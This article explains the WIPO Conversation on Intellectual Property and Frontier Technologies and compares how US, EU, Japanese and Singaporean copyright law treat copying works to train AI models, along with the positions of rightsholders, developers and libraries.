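# AI training, copyright and text-and-data-mining exceptions in the WIPO Conversation

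## What was the WIPO Conversation, and how did AI training come before it?

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the United Nations agency for patents, trademarks, designs and copyright. Between September 2019 and October 2025, it held twelve public meetings on how new technologies affect those rights. The series began as a conversation on AI and was later renamed the WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property and Frontier Technologies. Much of the discussion concerned the dispute over whether developers may copy books, pictures, songs and news articles to train AI systems without the copyright owners' permission.

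Developers train a model, the program at the core of an AI system, by adjusting it on a large collection of examples until it can predict or imitate them. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, take much of this material from the open internet. According to WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, these data sets often contain copyrighted text, images, designs and music. National laws differ on whether using such works for training requires permission.

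### An open forum with no power to make rules

WIPO reported that Francis Gurry, then its Director General, convened the first session in September 2019 as an open forum for member states and anyone else with an interest in the subject. Companies, universities, artists' organizations and private individuals could all take part. Under WIPO's *Procedures* (2020) for the third session, any member of the public could attend after registering, and participants could speak for three to five minutes each. WIPO also undertook to publish every written statement it received.

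According to WIPO's *Summary of Fourth Session* (2021), the purpose of the Conversation was to bring different groups together to exchange information and to support well-informed policy choices. Nobody voted, and nothing said there bound a government. Member states negotiate copyright matters in a different WIPO body, the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR). WIPO (2024) credits the Conversation with a guide to generative AI for businesses, a policy toolkit for regulators and intellectual property offices, and a series of clinics for small AI companies.

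WIPO's *IP and Frontier Technologies* reports nearly 17,000 participants from 172 countries across the twelve sessions. That total probably counts people once for each session they attended, because the figures for single sessions are already large. More than 2,000 people followed the second session, according to WIPO, and WIPO (2020) counted 1,573 registrations for the third. The fourth had over 1,000 live viewers, according to WIPO's *Data is the Fuel of the Future Economy* (2021). For the eighth, WIPO (2023) reported more than 2,000 people from 160 countries. WIPO slides put the tenth at about 1,500, and WIPO reported more than 1,700 for the twelfth. Because these figures mix registrations, viewers and participants, they are a poor guide to whether interest rose or fell.

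AI was the subject of most sessions but not all, as the list that WIPO keeps makes plain:

| Session | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 September 2019 | AI and intellectual property policy in general |
| 2 | 7–9 July 2020 | Protection for AI works and inventions; data |
| 3 | 4 November 2020 | Trademarks; capacity building |
| 4 | 22–23 September 2021 | Data |
| 5 | 2022 | New technologies for intellectual property offices |
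| 6 | 21–22 September 2022 | AI inventions |
| 7 | 2023 | The metaverse |
| 8 | 20–21 September 2023 | Generative AI |
| 9 | 13–14 March 2024 | Training data |
| 10 | 5–6 November 2024 | AI outputs |
| 11 | 23–24 April 2025 | Copyright infrastructure |
| 12 | 28–29 October 2025 | Synthetic media |

### Why training is a copyright matter

Copyright gives authors, or whoever has acquired their rights, the exclusive right to reproduce a work. Article 9 of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires member countries to grant that right. Copyright covers the way an author expresses something, but not facts, ideas or methods, which anyone may use.

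AI training and text and data mining (TDM) both involve the reproduction right because they start with copying. TDM is the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or other data for patterns, and lawmakers were regulating it before generative AI became a public issue. As the copyright blog Infojustice pointed out, anyone who wants to mine texts or train a machine needs a corpus, and building one means reproducing and storing the works in it.

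Luo Li's *Response to WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property and Frontier Technologies (Fourth Session)* describes the process in stages. Researchers first copy material in bulk and extract information from it, such as names, addresses or labels for the sentiment of a passage. They then store the refined data permanently and make temporary copies when they analyze it. Finally, the system produces outputs, which may resemble something it was trained on.

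Li, a law lecturer at Coventry University, argued that extraction should not count as infringement because it takes facts and ideas from a work, not its expression. Li granted that storing unauthorized copies of protected works infringes under existing law, but suggested that lawmakers reconsider this, since a person who remembers a novel does not infringe. This argument is stronger for extraction than for storage, because a data set can hold the complete novel word for word and a human memory almost never does. A court that accepted Li's view of extraction would still have to deal with the copy that made the extraction possible.

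A national law can make an exception to permit copying that would otherwise infringe copyright, but the Berne Convention limits these exceptions. Under Article 9, an exception must cover certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Lawyers call this the three-step test. Flexible doctrines must also pass it, including the American defence of fair use, under which a court weighs four factors case by case. Stephens and Bond report in *A report on the second session in WIPO's conversation* that the need for fair use to meet the test came up at that session.

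The treaty does not mention machine learning, and its wording gives each side some support, so how the test applies to training is open to argument. A rule that let every company copy everything would be hard to call a "special case". The condition about normal exploitation is harder to apply because the result may change with the market. Once publishers sell licences for training, an exception takes away sales they could have made. But Li observed that someone who extracts text from novels to build an automatic translator is not selling copies of them.

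### Issue 8: the questions of 2020

WIPO's Secretariat, its permanent staff, turned the first session into a list of questions. It published a draft in December 2019, received more than 250 submissions, and issued a revised paper in May 2020, WIPO's *Intellectual Property policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The part on training was Issue 8, "Infringement and Exceptions". It had eight questions, here in shortened form:

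1. Should the unauthorized use of "data subsisting in copyright works" for machine learning be an infringement of copyright?
2. If it is, how would that affect the development of AI and the free flow of data?
3. If it is, should the law make an explicit exception for training?
4. If it is, should there at least be an exception for limited purposes, such as research or non-commercial works made by users?
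5. If it is, how would existing TDM exceptions fit with it?
6. If it is, does licensing need help from policymakers, perhaps through mandatory collective management societies (bodies that license works for many owners at once)? Should the remedy be limited to fair payment?
7. How could anyone detect unauthorized use and enforce the law against it, and should developers have to keep logs of their training data?
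8. If an AI system generates by itself a work similar to one in its training data, is that copying, and who is the infringer?

Five of the eight questions assume that training infringes copyright. The paper has no corresponding set that assumes training is lawful, such as whether authors should still be paid. The opening question is about what the law should be, which let WIPO avoid stating the existing law.

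The draft's wording was worse because it reversed the logic. It asked whether training should infringe copyright and then, "If not", whether there should be an exception, but only an infringing act needs an exception. In its comments on the draft, User Rights Network proposed asking instead whether existing law should be understood to permit computational uses. WIPO corrected the logic but kept the question. It explained that where submissions contradicted each other, it had left the text unchanged to stay neutral.

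Matthew Sag, a law professor then at Loyola University Chicago, called the phrase "data subsisting in copyright works" "unhelpful, to say the least". The phrase blurs a distinction on which much of the dispute depends. Using an author's sentences as data may well infringe copyright, but copyright does not cover facts about those sentences, such as how often one word follows another. WIPO kept the phrase and defined it to mean protected expression, not mere ideas. The definition makes the question clearer, but it also adds an assumption that Li, for one, disputed.

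Many respondents had also raised ethics, privacy and technical standards, which WIPO left out because its mandate covers only intellectual property. A separate group of general copyright questions included two more about training: how to treat data sets that mix protected and public-domain works, and whether copyright makes AI systems more biased. The questions still had no agreed answer six years later, in 2026, when WIPO reissued the whole paper with a note calling it a remarkably accurate account of the challenges that still shape the discussion.

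### From data to generative AI, 2020–2023

The second session discussed Issue 8 on its last day, in July 2020. Stephens and Bond reported that several speakers described wider access to training data as a public good, partly because more varied data might reduce bias. Others doubted that ordinary research exceptions helped much when researchers could not keep their training data or share it with colleagues. Participants were also reminded that trade secrets, privacy, contracts and technical locks can all block access to data when copyright does not. Some contributors thought WIPO could help find the balance between developers and rightsholders.

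The fourth session, in 2021, widened the subject from copyright to data of every kind. WIPO asked how data fit into the intellectual property system and which other rules govern them. WIPO's *Data and Intellectual Property* refers readers back to Issue 8 on copyright. WIPO received only 19 written submissions, including Li's. The next three sessions covered other topics.

Generative AI brought training back to the Conversation in September 2023, when the eighth session gave it a separate panel on the first day, covering TDM exceptions, fair use and moral rights. WIPO's *Provisional Program* (2023) explained that more complete training data produce better output, but that some of the data are original works under copyright. Moral rights, which typically let authors insist on being named and object to distortions of their work, had not been part of Issue 8. They complicate any solution based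 on money, because paying authors does not give them credit for their work. On the second day, WIPO also invited governments to explain their thinking on training data and exceptions.

### "Training the Machines", March 2024

The ninth session, "Training the Machines – Bytes, Rights and the Copyright Conundrum", was the only one devoted to training data. Muhammadou Kah, the Gambia's ambassador in Geneva, chaired it. Daren Tang, Gurry's successor, opened it with a comparison to fax machines, video recorders and CDs. WIPO quoted him as saying that the intellectual property world had managed to adapt to all of them.

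WIPO's *Provisional Program* (2024) began with a panel called "Walking in each other's shoes", for which WIPO had listed a Sony Music executive, the creative director of a Zimbabwean comics studio, a lawyer and a policy scholar. A conversation on the neuroscience of learning came next. The topic is relevant because Li had relied on a comparison between human and machine learning, as people who think training should be free often do.

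Two presentations filled the rest of the morning. Mohan Kankanhalli, a computer scientist in Singapore, spoke on what training data do, in a slot meant to include "machine unlearning", the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. Unless unlearning works without much computing, consent has to come before training, because an author could not practically withdraw a work afterwards. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, then spoke on fair compensation. Anna Polo-Jansen confirms in *The 9th WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property and Frontier Technologies* that both appeared.

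The second panel, that afternoon, covered TDM provisions, fair use and other legal approaches, with speakers from the United States, South Africa, Japan, Spain, Brazil and Argentina. Nicola Lucchi, a professor of comparative law in Barcelona, contrasted the European and American positions. The third panel, titled "Does litigation really solve everything?", was to review pending and recent court cases, look back at the disputes over streaming, and consider which remedies courts might order.

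On the second day, the fourth panel discussed new regulation, especially the European Union's AI Act, which was then close to adoption. The moderator, the Colombian lawyer Yecid Rios, asked whether existing rules were enough. A talk was due to follow on whether model agreements could reduce the legal risk until new laws were in place.

The fifth panel was meant to find a way forward. WIPO suggested licensing, technical protection measures and lessons from copyright levies, which some countries charge on copying equipment or blank media and pay out to rightsholders. In its announcement of the panel, WIPO wrote that owners have a right to decide who can access their works and a right to fair payment, and contrasted these rights with developers' need for large amounts of data. This wording is less neutral than that of the 2020 paper. The second panel had met to discuss whether owners' rights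 extend to training, and a country with a broad exception would say that they do not.

The last afternoon had a session on language models in scientific research and a presentation of WIPO's guide to generative AI by the British lawyer Matt Hervey. Polo-Jansen also reports that Hervey spoke. Governments and intellectual property offices then had 75 minutes to compare their practice, and the open floor had 55. The whole program ran about twelve hours, so this was little time for people WIPO had not chosen as speakers. That suggests the event was meant to inform governments more than to draw out their positions.

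### Outputs, infrastructure and synthetic media

In November 2024 the tenth session turned from the data used to train AI models to the material they generate. Its main question was whether copyright should protect AI-generated material, but it also returned to the last question of Issue 8. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Output*, an event notice from an American rightsholders' group, lists among the topics whether outputs infringe the works in the training data. Questions about training and output are hard to separate, because an output that reproduces a protected work can be evidence that the developer copied the work, and may itself be a separate infringement.

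The eleventh session, in April 2025, addressed the practical questions about licensing and logs. Its subject was copyright infrastructure, meaning the registers, identifiers and licensing systems that rightsholders use to manage their works. WIPO divided the subject into four parts: existing infrastructure; protection against scraping and training; transparency and payment for training data; and AI outputs. WIPO said one panel would look at training data "beyond text and data mining exceptions and opt-out". An opt-out is a rightsholder's statement that excludes a work from an exception.

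The twelfth and last session, held that October, was about synthetic media, such as cloned voices and faked video. The main concern was people's likenesses, which copyright often does not protect. WIPO noted that creators' complaint about AI developers using their works without permission or payment still came up. WIPO has since moved its discussions of AI to the Global Forum on IP and AI, launched in November 2026.

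## Under which laws may developers train without permission?

The sessions compared four models: American fair use, the exceptions in Articles 3 and 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, and section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021. Fair use is a general standard that courts apply after the copying, while the others are written exceptions with conditions a developer can check in advance.

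| | US, section 107 | EU, Article 3 | EU, Article 4 | Japan, Article 30-4 | Singapore, section 244 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may copy? | Anyone | Research organizations, cultural heritage institutions | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| For what purpose? | Any, but a court weighs it | Scientific research | TDM for any purpose | Any purpose other than enjoying the work | Computational data analysis |
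| Is lawful access required? | Not expressly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can rightsholders opt out? | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Can a contract override it? | No rule in section 107 | No | Yes | No rule in Article 30-4 | No |

The last row matters because many websites forbid scraping in their terms of use. Article 7 of the EU directive makes such a term unenforceable against a research organization that relies on Article 3, but does not protect those who rely on Article 4. Section 187 of Singapore's Act voids terms that restrict its exception. In the United States and Japan, whether the term binds a developer depends on other law.

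### The United States: a case-by-case defence

Under section 107 of the US Copyright Act, a court weighs four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work or on its value.

A developer who wins on fair use owes the rightsholder nothing. In 2025, three US trial judges applied the four fair use factors to AI training and disagreed about the fourth, which is the effect of the use on the market for the copyrighted work.

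The first case was *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a startup that has since closed, sold a legal research tool. According to TechSpot's *Training an AI on someone else's editorial work isn't fair use* (2026), lawyers typed in questions and the tool returned passages from court opinions. Ross had trained it on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Klehr's *A Delaware Federal Court Rejects an AI Company's Fair Use Defense* reports that the first and fourth fair use factors favored Thomson Reuters and the other two favored Ross. The judge gave the fourth the most weight. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the judge found harm to both the market for legal research and a potential market for AI training data. It did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own tools.

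In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training language models on books without permission was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it was, because the purpose of training was so different from that of the books, but that downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm. But Chhabria thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, since a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals.

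Neither San Francisco judge counted lost fees for training licences as harm. Chhabria reasoned that the argument is circular, because authors lose those fees only if the law already requires a licence. The *Ross* judge did count harm to a potential market for training data. If other courts follow *Ross* on this point, almost any publisher that licenses its archive to AI companies will have evidence of harm.

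*Ross* has also gone furthest in the courts. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the ruling, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. It was the first appellate decision on AI training and fair use. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) made that argument for the Copyright Alliance. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use and objected to the court's handling of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways.

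The decision may apply less widely than Madigan hopes. The court itself called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*), and Ross had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor to Westlaw. A chatbot that writes new text does not compete in that way with every work in its training data. The decision also binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, not those in California or New York, where authors and publishers have brought many of the cases against chatbot developers.

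*AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and that Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it. *Bartz* ended in a settlement, so no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning.

### The European Union: one exception for research, another for everyone

Article 3 of the EU directive lets research organizations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for TDM in scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone copy for TDM, including companies, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, recounts that the European Commission's 2016 proposal had only the research exception. Member states' governments suggested a second, optional exception during negotiations, and the final directive required every member state to adopt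 it.

Rosati, a law professor in Stockholm, argues that even where rightholders have not reserved their rights, Article 4 covers developers only if they have lawful access and their use passes the three-step test. More fundamentally, Rosati argues that an exception for TDM cannot cover all the copying involved in AI training, because TDM may form part of training but is not the same thing. Rosati concludes that developers will need licences.

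There is also disagreement over who must prove whether an opt-out is valid. A Dutch court held in 2024 that the rightsholder had to prove that its reservation was adequate. Rosati would put the burden on the developer, because anyone who relies on an exception normally has to prove that its conditions are met, and one condition is that there is no valid reservation. The burden of proof could decide a case involving a publisher with thousands of pages.

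Article 3 may be more useful to companies than it looks. In 2024, a Hamburg court applied it to LAION, a German non-profit that had compiled a very large collection of links to images with their captions. Companies have used LAION's data to train image generators. Rosati criticizes the court for accepting, with little examination, that LAION is a research organization. Since the directive allows research organizations to work with commercial partners, Rosati expects developers to test whether such partnerships let them bypass the opt-outs in Article 4.

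The EU's highest court has yet to rule on these questions. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian operator of news sites complains about Google's chatbot Gemini. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the court, delivered an opinion. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considers that the TDM exception generally permits training on protected works. Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that the exception does not let developers take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or bypass technical protection, and that developers must respect machine-readable opt-outs.

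This is the best authority developers have so far, but it is weak. Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Like Company also relied on press publishers' special right over online uses of their publications, and Szpunar does not regard training as an online use. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it claimed no copyright in the articles. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. The opinion does not bind the judges, who began deliberating in November.

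*GEMA v OpenAI*, decided by the Munich Regional Court in November 2025, points to a further limit. GEMA, a German music rights society, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court held that the model contained the lyrics and that this stored text was a copy outside the TDM exception. In the court's view, the exception covers copying for analysis, and memorizing a song goes beyond analysis. OpenAI could still appeal when the court issued the judgment. A court could accept both this ruling and Szpunar's general view by permitting the copying that training requires but not the text that remains retrievable afterwards.

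Polo-Jansen reports that Nicola Lucchi raised a different worry about Article 4 at the ninth session. Lucchi thought the opt-out protected rightsholders better than American law but could put European developers at a disadvantage, because their American competitors would have more data to train on. Biga (2026) supports part of this in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta. Biga calls the opt-out balanced but finds that it gives up some of the economic growth that an unrestricted exception could bring. Biga also argues that rightsholders would keep their protection against infringing outputs even if training were unrestricted, but that protection would do little for a news site whose readers now get the same facts from a chatbot.

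Lucchi's point was stronger in March 2024 than it is now, because it assumes that American developers may use works whose owners object, and after *Ross* they cannot be sure of that. A European company can use unreserved works under a written rule, while an American one needs a court to decide whether its use is lawful. Copyright is also territorial, so the law that applies is normally that of the place where the copying happens. A European company can train abroad, and an American company that trains in Europe has to respect opt-outs there.

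### Japan: how close to a "machine learning paradise"?

Japan introduced the world's first TDM exception in 2009 and broadened it in 2018. Article 30-4 now permits anyone to use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. Counting how often a novelist uses each word, for example, is not enjoyment. The article lists data analysis among its examples of permitted uses. The exception does not apply where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner".

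Ueno, a law professor in Tokyo, has called Japan a "paradise for machine learning". In *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, Ueno considers this exception stronger than its foreign counterparts. It does not restrict who does the analysis, why they do it or what kinds of act they perform. It also does not require lawful access, and rightsholders cannot opt out.

The Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA), which represents 1,361 companies, rejected the label at the ninth session. In *Our Thoughts on Training Data and Copyright*, Murakami argued on JIPA's behalf that a developer needs permission if the use has even a slight purpose of enjoyment alongside the analysis, or if it falls under the proviso. Murakami said that in that sense Japan was not so different from other countries.

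Japan's exception has limits, as Murakami says, but the comparison with other countries is hard to accept. The same presentation reported a Japanese government council's view that ignoring an opt-out, or training on infringing copies, does not automatically count as unreasonable prejudice. Under Article 4 of the EU directive, by contrast, the exception does not cover a work whose rightsholder has validly opted out.

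The council published its conclusions, the "General Understanding on AI and Copyright", on March 15, 2024, the day after the ninth session closed. They are guidance and do not bind the courts. Ueno, who sat on the subcommittee that drafted them, explains how they treat mixed purposes. If a developer further trains an existing model to reproduce the original expression in the new material, one of the purposes is enjoyment, so Article 30-4 does not apply. Some Japanese lawyers disagree and argue that data analysis is always permitted because the statute lists it as a permitted purpose.

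Purpose is hard to prove, so the council also considered what a court may infer from outputs. One output that overlaps with a training work is not normally enough to show a purpose of enjoyment, but a court may treat overlaps that occur "remarkably frequently" as one sign of it. The council added "remarkably" to an earlier draft after Ueno objected that developers would otherwise feel obliged to prevent frequent overlaps to keep the exception. JIPA had a similar concern. Murakami warned against inferring purpose from results, since developers build general models with no specific use in mind.

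The subcommittee also argued over models trained on one artist's work to imitate that artist's style. Most members thought this did not trigger the proviso as long as the outputs copied no protected expression, because copyright does not cover style. Ueno agrees. Several other members thought that taking away demand for the artist's work could be unreasonable prejudice, and the final text records their view.

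The proviso clearly applies to databases that someone sells for use in TDM. If a newspaper sells its archive in that form and a developer copies the same articles from its website instead of paying, the developer may infringe the copyright in the database, though not in the individual articles. The same may hold if the newspaper's past business suggests that it plans to sell such a database and the developer gets around its block on AI crawlers.

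Three Japanese newspapers, the *Yomiuri*, *Nikkei* and *Asahi*, sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025. Their complaints concern articles that Perplexity retrieves to answer users' questions, so the cases may reveal little about training.

### Singapore: a broad purpose with strict conditions on access

Section 244 permits anyone, including a company, to copy a work for "computational data analysis" or to prepare it for such analysis. Section 243 defines the term to include extracting information from a work with a computer program and using a work as an example to "improve the functioning of a computer program" in relation to that type of data. The second part comes closer to describing machine learning than anything in the EU directive or the Japanese statute.

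The statute gives the example of a program that learns to recognize images. Its definition does not distinguish between recognizing existing articles and generating new ones, so a publisher who relied on that difference would seem to have a weak argument. But Rosati, whose study also covers Singapore, concludes that no country's exception or fair use defence fully covers AI training.

Singapore is stricter than Japan about how the developer obtains and handles the material. The developer must have lawful access to it, and someone who bypasses a paywall does not. If the source is itself an infringing copy, the exception normally applies only when the developer did not know this. If the copy came from a site that flagrantly infringes copyright, the developer must also have had no reasonable way of knowing that the site did so. The developer may not use the copies for any other purpose, and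 may pass them on only so that others can verify the results or take part in joint research. A company could therefore train its own model under section 244 but could not sell the data set.

### 10,000 articles under each law

Suppose a company copies 10,000 news articles to train a general chatbot. Of these, 6,000 are free to read online, 3,000 are free to read but carry a machine-readable opt-out, and 1,000 come from a pirate site. The company bypasses no technical barriers and does not want the chatbot to repeat the articles. All the copying takes place in the country whose law applies.

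| Law | 6,000 open | 3,000 with opt-out | 1,000 pirated | Total permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fair use | Only a court can say | Only a court can say | Only a court can say | None for certain |
| EU, Article 4 | Yes | No | No | 6,000 |
| EU, Article 3 (research organizations only) | Yes | Yes | No | 9,000 |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Yes | Yes, unless the proviso applies | Yes, unless the proviso applies | Up to 10,000 |
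| Singapore, section 244 | Yes | Yes | No, if the company knew | 9,000 |

In the United States, the company would have a good fair use argument for the 9,000 articles from lawful sites if the court reasoned as Alsup did. The opt-out has no legal force under section 107, but a publisher could use it as evidence that the publisher sells licences, which would help its case if the court followed *Ross*. The pirated articles carry the most risk. Alsup would have held the company liable for keeping them in a permanent library, but Meta won in *Kadrey* even though it had downloaded books from pirate collections.

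The figure of 6,000 for Article 4 depends on the EU's highest court agreeing with Szpunar. It could also fall if the chatbot has memorized some of the articles, as in the Munich case. The company cannot use Article 3, but a university doing scientific research could use it to copy the 3,000 reserved articles as well. The university could not copy the pirated articles, because Article 3 also requires lawful access.

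In Japan, a court would have to decide whether the proviso excludes any of the 4,000 articles in the last two groups. The council's guidance suggests that neither the opt-out nor the pirate source would be enough on its own to exclude an article. If the company had wanted the chatbot to reproduce the articles, Article 30-4 would cover none of the 10,000.

The 9,000 articles that Singapore's exception covers include those with an opt-out, because section 244 does not let rightsholders reserve their works and a machine-readable notice, unlike a paywall, does not block access. For the other 1,000, a court would ask what the company knew about the pirate site. A company that knew the site was pirating articles could still plead fair use, which Singapore's Act also recognizes, but a judge would again have to decide.

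### Latin America: no exception to rely on

In much of Latin America, the company probably could not copy any of the 10,000 articles without permission. According to Infojustice, speakers at the eighth session found the region's exceptions too narrow even for TDM research. The exceptions cover quotation and traditional teaching, and a researcher who builds a collection of texts for a computer to analyze is doing neither. The laws list each exception individually and have no flexible clause, like fair use, that could cover a new technology.

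Infojustice found little sign that governments in the region were about to change this. Only eight of nineteen countries had an AI strategy in 2023. Five of the eight mentioned intellectual property in general terms, and only Brazil was actively dealing with copyright in its AI policy. Infojustice, which favors broader rights for users, recommended wider exceptions for digital uses and more uniform laws across the region. A country could widen its exceptions and still require commercial developers to get permission, for example by adopting a rule like the EU's Article 3 that lets its universities analyze texts.

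## What did rightsholders, developers and research users ask for?

In the Conversation, authors' organizations asked that AI training require permission and payment. Developers' lawyers argued that training needs no licence, while libraries and academics wanted research exceptions that also work across borders.

### Authors and performers: permission, payment and records

The International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers (CISAC) represents more than five million creators through 225 member societies. In its statement to the eighth session, CISAC (2023) asked that creators be free to license their works for training or to refuse, and it opposed broad new exemptions. It also argued that collective management organizations (CMOs) could handle the licensing efficiently. CISAC has an interest in this arrangement because its own members would do the licensing.

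CISAC (2024) made more detailed demands at the ninth session. It said lawmakers should not extend TDM exceptions to commercial training where rightsholders cannot opt out. It also said developers should obtain licences, pay fairly for them, keep detailed records of the works they train on and show those records to rightsholders. The records matter because an author who cannot find out that a developer copied a book cannot ask for payment or sue.

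CISAC's condition about opt-outs would rule out exceptions like Japan's and Singapore's for commercial training, but it leaves room for a narrow version of the EU's Article 4. The European Writers' Council, which represents 220,000 authors, would not accept even that. Its *EWC joined the WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property (IP) and Frontier Technologies* (2024) reports that Secretary General Nicole Pfister Fetz told the ninth session that "Opt-out is not an option" because it shifts the work and the cost to authors. The Council also denies that generative AI is a form of TDM, which would mean that Article 4 does not apply and developers need permission for every book, even if its author has not objected. The two bodies may differ because CISAC represents collecting societies, which can object on behalf of their whole repertoire, while the Council represents writers, who may have to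 object alone.

The Council summed up its demands as authorisation, remuneration and transparency. It considered existing copyright law adequate but weakly enforced, so it opposed new exceptions, a treaty and non-binding international rules. Its demand for transparency would probably still require new law somewhere, because copyright law does not normally oblige companies to publish a list of what they have copied.

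Polo-Jansen reports that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA stressed the human labor behind training data and agreed that compensation should reflect how much of the data consists of protected works and how developers use them. A studio usually owns the copyright in a film, so licensing fees go to the studio, and actors, unlike many novelists, get a share only if their contracts or the law provide for one. Speakers at the session considered consent even more important when the person whose face or voice is in a recording does not own it.

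### Developers: too many works to license, and nothing republished

WIPO listed staff of OpenAI, Stability AI, Microsoft and Google as speakers at the eighth session. The speakers at the ninth included Joseph Gratz, who, according to WIPO's *Speakers Profiles* (2024), represented OpenAI and Stability AI in all their pending US copyright cases. At the eleventh, Andrew Gass argued against licensing. He was a lawyer for five technology companies that rightsholders had sued over language models.

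Gass began with the quantity of training data, and PYMNTS's *Opt-Out Flops Out At WIPO Meeting on AI and IP* (2025) reports two of the figures. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model regarded as small on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the hundred-year archive of the *New York Times* has 5.5 billion words. At roughly four tokens to three words, matching DeepSeek's data would take about 2,000 archives of that size. Much of the web also consists of pages whose authors would be hard to trace, let alone pay.

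This is a good argument against negotiating with every owner, but it does not show that developers need any particular work. By the same arithmetic, a company that left out the *Times* would lose about 0.05% of its data. The loss might matter more than that, because quality also counts. Polo-Jansen reports Mohan Kankanhalli's point that limited or poor data lead to poor output, and adds that copyrighted works are useful because they are the kind of thing people recognize and enjoy. If so, edited journalism is worth more to a developer than its share of the data, which is also a reason to pay for it.

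OpenAI made a broader claim outside the Conversation, in written evidence to a committee of Britain's House of Lords in late 2023. It said that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible, because copyright covers almost every kind of human expression. This is a strong reason not to limit developers to old books, but it does not settle whether they should pay for newer ones.

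Gass also argued that AI companies analyze existing works to extract "uncopyrightable facts" about the world and about genres. The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE), a coalition of companies and research organizations, had argued much the same at the second session. EARE (2020) described the copies as incidental storage of lawfully accessed works. It said the results contain no substantial part of those works and do not interfere with publishers' business.

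EARE's description suits a program that looks for links between genes and diseases in medical papers, but it suits a chatbot less well, since the Munich court found that ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics from its training data. EARE spoke only of works that the user had accessed lawfully, so its argument does not support developers who downloaded pirated books.

### Libraries and researchers: copies that can cross borders

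The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA), which speaks for more than 2.5 million libraries, argued at the second session that anyone with legitimate access to a work should be free to mine it: "the right to read should be the right to mine". It asked WIPO to explore an enforceable exception that would work across borders.

The Global Expert Network on Copyright User Rights, a group of academics and lawyers, described the problem of sharing research data across borders. Suppose a researcher in the EU lawfully builds a database of articles and wants to send it to a partner in the United States, where mining is also lawful. Flynn, Geiger and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing User Rights for Research in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the EU exception covers reproducing the articles but not communicating them to others, so it is unclear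 at best whether the researcher may send the database. None of the laws they reviewed expressly allowed it.

They modeled their proposal on the Marrakesh Treaty, which lets organizations in one member country send books in accessible formats to blind readers in another. They wanted the SCCR to consider a similar rule for research materials. This would be narrower than a worldwide training exception, because researchers could share only what they had already produced lawfully.

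They also opposed limiting exceptions to non-commercial work. They cited BlueDot, a private company that scanned 100,000 news reports in 65 languages a day and spotted the coronavirus outbreak. An exception for universities alone would not have covered it. Because extending the exception to every company would also cover chatbot developers, Flynn and colleagues preferred an open test of whether each use is fair to the author. That would give users somewhat less certainty, a major concern for IFLA. In its separate statement on TDM, IFLA says only exceptions written into statutes can give legal certainty, and it rejects licensing as unworkable because the sources are so numerous and varied.

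In *Copyright and AI*, Love (2025) proposed different rules for different subjects. James Love, who works for the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, told a side event of the SCCR that rules for recorded music or art should not carry over to the papers and data used in medical research. This seems a sensible starting point. A cancer researcher needs the findings in a paper and does not compete with its authors for readers, whereas someone who trains a music generator intends to produce more music. The division is harder to apply to general chatbots, because developers train the same model on medical papers and novels.

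### Does AI output replace the works it came from?

CISAC told WIPO that AI-generated text, music and images could substitute for human works. EARE had seen no such harm in 2020, but it was describing tools that find patterns. Research users partly share CISAC's concern. IFLA's statement on TDM supports sharing mining results only if they do not substitute for the originals, and Flynn and colleagues defend uses that do not communicate an author's expression to the public.

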